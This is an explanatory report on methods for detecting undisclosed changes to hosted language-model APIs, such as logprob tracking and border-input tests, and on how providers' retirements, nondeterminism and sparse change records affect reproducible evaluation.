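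With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training on unrelated material. After Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had been trained on code for only 42 steps, the test detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Swapping in a different model was the easiest change to detect, with 100% power except between closely related Llama models, where power fell to about 75%.

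In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of them one of four Llama models as served by one of nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, including every Perplexity endpoint. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and that is an entirely different model. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than $1 even on the most expensive endpoint.

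A failed test does not show that a company was cheating, because it could have made a mistake in a sampling setting. It also does not show that the company's answers were worse, because distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark. A pass is not conclusive either, because requiring a difference from both versions and comparing characters instead of tokens reduced the test's power. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed practices that alter a model's output. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantisation and passed every test. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

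### Reading one token: logprob tracking

The text of an answer shows which token the system picked at each step, but not how probable the alternatives were. Some APIs also return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the leading candidates, usually the top 5 to 20. Chauvin and colleagues showed that these numbers can be used to detect a change from a single token of output.

The tester sends "x", requests one token with its logprobs, and repeats this to collect a set of N responses. Later the tester collects a second set in the same way. For each token t, the tester calculates its average logprob in the first set, ā₁(t), and in the second, ā₂(t). The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference over all n tokens that appear in either set:

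S = (1/n) × Σₜ |ā₁(t) − ā₂(t)|

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average logprob, first set | Average logprob, second set | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| X | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| Hello | −3.00 | −3.35 | 0.35 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so S = 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Sometimes a token is missing from a response because it was not among the leading candidates. The tester then gives it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

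A permutation test checks whether 0.20 is more than ordinary fluctuation. The tester pools the responses from both sets, splits them at random into two new sets of the original size and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If nothing changed, random splits should give an S as large as the real one fairly often. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.008, which is good evidence of a change.

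A one-letter prompt is enough to reveal a change because most ways of modifying a model, such as further training or quantisation, alter all or nearly all of its weights. This slightly shifts the probabilities even for prompts unrelated to the change. Prompts of up to 33 tokens were only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods on changes of known size. It takes an open-weight model and produces 58 altered versions. Some have between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, some lack a fraction of their weights, and others contain random noise. They applied it to five models and compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The score in the table is the AUC, the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different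 than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, with one round of sampling per hour. Comparing ten rounds with ten others therefore requires 20 hours of data.

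The low score for Model Equality Testing is compatible with its earlier 77.4% power, because many TinyChange modifications are far smaller than quantisation. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half were removed. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that adds a small number of adjustable parameters. One LoRA step changed a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. This weakness could matter in practice because Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the techniques for its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

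### What logprob tracking found on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They had no list of true changes to check against, so they set a strict threshold for reporting one. Each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 responses and calculated S. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, calculated over 100 values. An S of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less probable. The second condition guards against false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

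They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table adds up the observation time across each provider's endpoints, so watching two endpoints for six months each counts as one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
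| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because companies hosting such models supplied most of the endpoints, but the rates also differ. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or 1.08 a year. Published weights do not guarantee that every company serves them the same way from month to month. Two of the 37 alarms may be duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

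At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have produced about six alarms, but they produced none, which is evidence of stability. One of them served the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which showed no detectable change between June and December 2025. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 distinct fingerprints for the same snapshot. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that a provider can keep changing its servers without much effect on the model's answers. The first study's strict alarm could have missed smaller changes. That study also covered only APIs, so it provides no evidence about ChatGPT, and its ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

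Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied any particular change.

The data sometimes gave a clue to the cause. On one Chutes endpoint the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the company made a superficial change to the tokenizer. On Crusoe's DeepSeek-R1 endpoint a different token became the most likely answer to "x". That is a larger shift, but new weights, new software or a new system prompt could each have caused it.

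### Prompts on the edge: B3IT

Logprob tracking works only where the API returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to models from many providers, and only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned logprobs. For APIs that don't return them, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. B3IT sends carefully chosen prompts and reads only one token of text from each response.

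A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token. At a low temperature even a tiny change breaks the tie. Take two tokens that share all the probability, and suppose that an update raises the logit of one of them by 0.01. The formula for temperature gives that token these probabilities before and after the update:

| Temperature | Tokens tied at first | Token already ahead by one logit |
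|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to distinguish 50% from 50.25% reliably. At 0.001, the same update moves a prompt with two tied tokens from 50% to nearly 100%, so a handful of answers is enough. When one token leads by a full logit, a low temperature hides the update because the model picks that token every time, before and after.

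Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small changes. How easy a change is to detect depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. The square of this ratio includes 1/T², where T is the temperature, multiplied by a measure of how much the chosen token varies. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token is most likely, because the variation shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. If several tokens are tied for most likely, the variation remains and the ratio grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights.

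Exact ties ought to be vanishingly rare, because logits can take any value. But computers store logits with limited precision, so close values can round to the same number, and the ordinary fluctuations described earlier can tip a near-tie either way. This makes border inputs common enough to find by trial and error:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature 0. Keep any prompt that produces more than one first token. Three tries will expose an evenly tied prompt 75% of the time.
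2. Send each of five such prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the shares. The measure of difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' shares, so a move from 50/50 to 100/0 scores 0.5.
4. Average the scores over the five prompts.

The average matters because three answers to one prompt are weak evidence. Even if nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely tokens will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time. This is much less likely to happen on all five prompts.

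On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best text-only method, Model Equality Testing adapted to run at temperature 0, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT costs more than logprob tracking, but for an API that returns no logprobs, it is about 30 times cheaper than the next best method.

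### B3IT on live endpoints

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 76% with 2,000. Some reasoning models answer only after producing reasoning tokens, and paying for those tokens raised the figure to 78%. Two endpoints on Amazon's cloud hid the reasoning, so B3IT could not access the first token.

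These percentages apply mainly to cheap models, because the selection favoured the least expensive endpoints and left out any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes most flagship models. An earlier search of 93 endpoints included some more expensive ones. It found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none for the same model on Amazon's cloud in nearly 15,000 requests.

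The monitoring trial used that earlier set. The researchers kept the 53 endpoints with at least one border input and tested them every 24 hours for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is almost three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, and eight is a small number.

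One of the eight alarms matched a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI's changelog announced that the company was redirecting Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. The update was therefore not silent, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old ID without knowing the model had changed. Two more alarms, on DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time Together AI redirected its own version of that model. The researchers suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar switch, but have no confirmation.

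Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, although the behaviour should change smoothly. Some providers may have special code for exactly 0. Anyone who uses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore be testing a slightly different system from the one other customers use. Chauvin is continuing to monitor APIs and preparing a website with live results.

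### Later tests, and one confirmed cause

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a continuous monitoring system that sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint, so it does not need to search for new ones after a change. Each round takes 800 short requests. The system turns the answers into numerical vectors and measures how far they are from those of a baseline round. It also adds up the evidence over successive rounds, so a small but lasting shift can eventually trigger an alarm.

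Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor by altering a model on their own server. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantisation in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They also compared companies serving one version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In November 2025 the monitor detected no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint, but raised an alarm in nearly every round on DeepInfra's. Such constant alarms may mean that a company spreads requests over different kinds of hardware rather than repeatedly updating the model.

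In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at another company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Companies rarely confirm such changes.

Other recent tests look for fraud by resellers, which have a financial reason to answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which only 15% of requests went to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating the share of requests a reseller diverts.

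A reseller test must not flag a company merely for using a different temperature or adding a default system prompt, and *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem. The method runs the advertised model locally and scores each answer by how improbable it is under that model. It then adjusts a single temperature to remove any shift common to all the answers, and counts those that are still far too improbable. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model.

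The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no sign of unusual settings. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of catching a reseller that diverted 10% of them to another model. In one of the other three, it never detected an older Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, among longer answers from its successor. A version of Model Equality Testing that had to tolerate the same range of configurations never detected 10% substitution on short answers, but Gao and colleagues designed the test for the easier task of finding any difference from an agreed reference.

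*API-TAIL* ignores a new default temperature because the reseller is still serving the right model. Chauvin and colleagues consider the same change worth reporting because it can break an application or make an experiment impossible to repeat. The choice of test therefore depends on whether a customer wants to know if the right model is being served or if anything has changed. *API-TAIL* also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

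### What outside tests can miss

An alarm shows that two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain, but not why they differ or whether the difference matters. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of training that no user would notice. A silent update has to have a material effect, so an alarm alone does not establish one. The tester also has to check the provider's change records in case the change was announced. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test first and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm.

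The reverse error, missing a real change, is more serious for public accountability. A test that sends "x" to an API will not detect a change that affects only certain topics. It would have had little chance of detecting the changes to Fable 5's biology classifier or ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations, because a single letter has no biological or emotional content. A tester could add prompts on sensitive topics, but would have to guess which topics to cover.

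Faults that affect a small share of requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing error began in August 2025, it sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A monitor sending one request an hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, and one odd response among that day's 24 would hardly have changed the daily average. Catching such a fault early takes far more requests, and only the provider has large numbers of them.

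Tests that read only the first token can also miss changes later in the answer. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token. Comparing whole answers could catch this but would cost much more. APIs can also restrict testing. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which made one-token monitoring through OpenRouter impossible. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had contract terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

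All these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any other requests. A provider that recognised them could give the tester consistent answers while serving something different to other users. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because inconsistencies could appear elsewhere and discovery would do more damage than an undisclosed update. Testers can make evasion harder by making their requests resemble ordinary traffic. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not certify that a company is serving the model faithfully, since the test covers only the sampled answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside testing can reveal unintended changes, but proving a system's identity is considerably harder when the provider is determined to evade the tests. Cryptographic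 proof would offer stronger assurance, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

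## Running evaluations on a system that may change

Most evaluators want to know how well a system translates code or reads radiology reports, not whether its provider has changed it. They also want the score to still be informative a year later. If a later run gives a different score, the system may have changed, but the difference could also come from the choice of questions, the scoring or chance. A 2023 dispute about GPT-4 shows how easily these causes are confused.

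### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the study's first version, the March snapshot correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes and the June snapshot 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

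Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score 0%, even if neither could recognise a prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factor below 30, so that the last digit didn't reveal the answer. The March snapshot called almost all of these prime as well, while the June snapshot called almost every number composite. They argued that the default guess had changed and that the ability to recognise primes had been poor all along. They distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in its initial training, from its behaviour on a particular prompt, which later fine-tuning can easily alter.

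Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that called every number prime would now score only 50%, so that can't explain the 84%. But the score is weak evidence that the March snapshot of GPT-4 could tell whether a difficult number was prime. The new composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called these composite and all other numbers prime would also score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have worked that way. When the researchers read eight of the March answers, they found mostly sound logic with some slips in arithmetic.

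The change in behaviour is much better established. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. Accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a task that could not be answered with a yes-or-no guess, which was to count the numbers in a range that have a certain arithmetical property. A different prompt might have brought the written reasoning back. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to someone whose software relied on the old behaviour.

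Both sides could test their explanations because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and GPT-4's full answers, and OpenAI still offered both snapshots. An evaluator who had kept only the scores would have missed that the answers had become shorter.

### When the scoring tool changes

The system under test can stay the same while the tool that scores it changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied the Perspective API, a hosted classifier that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

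Such a shift can distort comparisons between models, because researchers often copy older scores instead of recalculating them. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of its 37 models. The measured share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which changed 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd.

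They also rescored UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its toxicity score for the worst of 25 answers to each prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and they found no announcement that explained the drop. UDDIA's developers had compared it with baseline scores copied from an earlier paper. Because Perspective had become more lenient, such a comparison favors the newer method.

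Perspective's maintainers say scores may change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to date every score and to rescore the baselines together with the new results. For a running benchmark, they recommend that the organisers rescore a fixed control set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores change. The same advice makes sense for evaluators who use a hosted language model to grade answers, since the grader can change too.

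### What to record

Rescoring is possible only if someone has kept the original answers. The table lists what an evaluator should store with each result and what can go wrong if it is missing.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model ID sent, and model name in the response | In May 2025 the name in the response showed one developer that Google had redirected a dated Gemini ID |
| Date and time of each request | If a provider later discloses a fault, the evaluator can remove the affected answers |
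| App or API, and the company serving the model | Azure filters content by default on OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own API does not |
| System prompt, tools and app version | Anthropic's 2026 length limit affected Claude Code but not the API |
| Reasoning effort and output limit | A change in thinking time can alter answers under the same model name |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | Many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than just above it |
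| Full prompts and raw answers | Others can rescore them or notice a change in habit |
| Name, version and date of the scoring tool | Perspective gave the same texts lower scores in 2023 than in 2020 |

Even a complete record requires some trust in the provider. Abraham and Bucknall note that the model name in an API response is the provider's own statement. They found no public way to check, at any of nine providers, that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match those of the evaluated system.

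None of the seven providers that had both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Researchers who want to measure a model should therefore use the API with a snapshot's ID. If they want to know what patients see when asking about their symptoms, they have to test the app itself, and should present the result as a finding about that app on those dates, with the subscription plan and settings.

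### What seeds, temperature 0 and fingerprints do

To make a run repeatable, many evaluators set the temperature to 0 or supply a seed, a number that fixes the random draws at higher temperatures. Neither setting fixes the model's output probabilities.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much a model's answers can still vary at temperature 0. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Because each token depends on those before it, one small difference can change the rest of an answer.

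Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

On a server, the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum between several of them and adds up the parts, which changes the rounding. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a customer can't control how many other people are using the server.

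Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that calculations ran in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can make this change and accept the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted API needs the provider to make it. The problem is worse for reasoning models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. The number and type of chips also affect the output, as does the batch size.

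When OpenAI introduced the seed setting in November 2023, its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered only "(mostly) consistent outputs". It told developers to watch the system_fingerprint field, because a new value meant that changes on OpenAI's side might affect the answers. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, written for customers of the same models on Azure, warned that answers can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. A new fingerprint is also weak evidence of a new model, since Ristea and Mavroudis saw dated snapshots return dozens of fingerprints.

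These controls are now disappearing. OpenAI has archived its 2023 guide. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that the older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer Responses interface doesn't have one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects and warns that newer reasoning models may not support the same settings as other models. An evaluator repeating a 2023 protocol may therefore find that some of its settings no longer exist.

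Even a perfect seed would not be enough to make an evaluation reproducible. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish controls that reduce variation within one snapshot from reproducible replay, which also requires the same snapshot to remain in service. Asking each question several times and reporting the spread is safer than assuming that temperature 0 has removed the variation.

### Control sets and the number of questions

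An evaluator can check whether the system changed during a study by sending it the same control questions at the start and the end, with identical settings. If the study lasts several weeks, repeating these questions every few days helps show when any change happened. Baseline models should go through the same procedure at the same time, because a score copied from an old paper may come from a different snapshot, system prompt or scoring tool.

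A control set that is too small can miss a change that matters. Suppose a system answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and later 77% of another 500. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a single run, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For the difference between two independent runs, the two variances add up:

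√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The 3-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about a quarter of comparisons. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a test of this size would detect a real 3-point drop only about one time in five. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator needs this many questions in each run:

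n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Using the same questions both times usually reduces the number, because questions that the system always gets right, or always gets wrong, no longer add noise. Only the questions whose result changes count. Suppose that 7% go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, which again makes a net drop of 3 points. The calculation becomes:

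n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 950

If answers vary more from run to run, more questions switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the saving is smaller. A drop of this size can matter in practice. Anthropic removed a line from Claude Code's system prompt after measuring a 3% drop in one evaluation. Cheap monitors such as logprob tracking and B3IT can be used to check for smaller changes between full runs, but they do not measure accuracy.

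### What published studies leave out

Many researchers do not report even the exact model version. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of use and 16.7% the temperature or similar settings. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), a review of research on medical advice from chatbots, found that 39.4% of the studies gave the date of their queries.

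TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models, appeared in July 2024. Suh and colleagues found that almost the same share of papers stated the model version before and after its release, while the share that published their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. However, their review covers only five months after the release, and many of the papers from those months probably reported experiments finished before the checklist came out.

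Software engineering has similar gaps. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found versioning faults in 32.2% of 640 papers, and in 40.8% of those from 2025. These faults include missing versions of datasets and software packages as well as models. The rise may partly reflect a different sample, because the 2025 papers, unlike the earlier ones, come mostly from three leading conferences. Half of the 34 papers from 2025 that had earned a conference badge for sharing their materials still had a versioning fault.

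In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat published experiments that used commercial LLMs. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team found only five usable. They ran four of the five studies 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times. They partly reproduced the results of two studies and could not reproduce those of the other three.

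One of the three studies that could not be reproduced had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. The repeat runs gave roughly 46% to 55%. Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a GPT-4 snapshot, because the original paper had not said which one it used, and they had to build their own environment for running the translated programs. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

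Ten of the 18 sets of materials did not specify the dated model version, and retired models prevented all or part of at least four studies from being reproduced. Missing files and unspecified software versions were slightly more common obstacles, so specifying the model version would not have been enough to make most of these studies reproducible. The team also found no sign that studies that specified the version were more reproducible, though five studies are too few to settle that.

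Missing version information also affects reviews that combine many studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care for pooling results under the label "GPT-4", which covered several snapshots between 2023 and 2026, and for not collecting testing dates. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that such labels can hide different models, but pointed out that they had collected versions and evaluation dates where the original studies reported them, and had published these in an appendix. When a study gives neither, Zhang suggests using its publication date to rule out later snapshots, since a paper from September 2023 cannot have used a model released that November.

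### When a provider retires a snapshot

Researchers cannot repeat a test on a model that is no longer available, however well they recorded the original test. OpenAI classes each API model as active, deprecated (still usable, but with a retirement announced) or shut down. According to OpenAI's table, quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*, the GPT-5 snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 will shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. An email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* gave customers three to six months' warning of a set of retirements in 2026, which can be less time than a journal takes to peer-review a paper.

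The March 2023 snapshot from the prime-number dispute is also no longer available, according to the hobby site Killed by OpenAI. Anyone can still reanalyse the answers that Chen and colleagues published, but outsiders cannot test the snapshot with new questions.

Another host sometimes keeps a model available after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. This gives researchers more time, but they would be using a different company's serving layer.

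In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retiring models restricts research on them, but said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the promise does not in itself give researchers access in the meantime. In February 2026, Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it had retired in January, by announcing that the model would stay available to paying Claude users and, by request, on the API. The promise also doesn't cover the old system prompts, classifiers and sampling code, which researchers would need to repeat an old evaluation faithfully.

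Evaluators can prepare for a model's retirement by running the old and new snapshots on the same questions while both are available, so that later researchers know how much their scores differ. Including an open-weight model as a baseline also helps, because anyone who keeps a copy of its weights can run it again. The hosting company Replicate makes rerunning a model easier by identifying each deployed version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, and by keeping older versions available through its API.

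## Writing a useful change record

People can learn how a hosted system has changed by testing it from outside or by reading the provider's change records, which are dated public entries that state what the company changed, in which product and with what effect. Outside testing is getting harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told developers that the model returns no log probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Logprob tracking cannot monitor such a model, and B3IT probably can't either, because it needs a temperature close to zero. Outsiders therefore depend more on providers' change records.

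### One OpenAI update in four places

OpenAI publishes a lot about its changes but spreads it over several pages. On 6 August 2026 it gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name. Someone who wanted to understand the update had four places to look:

- In the API changelog, OpenAI recorded that the alias chat-latest now pointed to a newer snapshot. It did not describe how the answers would differ, and it posted much the same notice for updates in June, October and November.
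- In the ChatGPT release notes, OpenAI promised "more reliable facts, more focused answers". It added that Codex, its coding tool, and Work, its agent for longer tasks, were not changing.
- In the Model Release Notes, OpenAI posted nothing about the update.
- In a system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), it published test results for the new version.

The system card is by far the most useful of these. Codex and Work still ran the old version, so two models shared one name, and OpenAI labeled them July and August to tell them apart. The card includes bad results as well as good ones. On three sets of difficult prompts, the August version made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced for everyday chat. But in long simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had designed to be hard, the share of replies that complied with its policies fell from 96.7%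 to 90.1%, so the violation rate tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live users.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of each update. It did so for this update, but a subscriber who read only the release notes would not have learned about them. The card's tables on disallowed content, mental health and health advice compare the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant and earlier models, but not with the July version. Someone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol since July cannot tell from these tables what changed.

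OpenAI's Model Release Notes vary in how much detail they give about each change. In some entries OpenAI names the component it changed, such as the system prompt or the router. In November 2024 it announced an update to GPT-4o mini in one sentence, naming the model and the users who would get the update but not saying what had changed. Later entries describe the effects of changes, some more precisely than others. Anyone can count teasers such as "You'll never believe…" to check OpenAI's March 2026 statement that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer of them, but there is no similar way to check its May statement that GPT-5.5 Instant had become "more natural".

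OpenAI also logs revisions there to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 18 August 2026, for example, OpenAI clarified how a model should handle false premises. An evaluator can use such an entry to judge whether a change in behaviour was intended. But the entry doesn't include a model or the date the new text starts to affect answers, so it is little help in working out when the behaviour changed.

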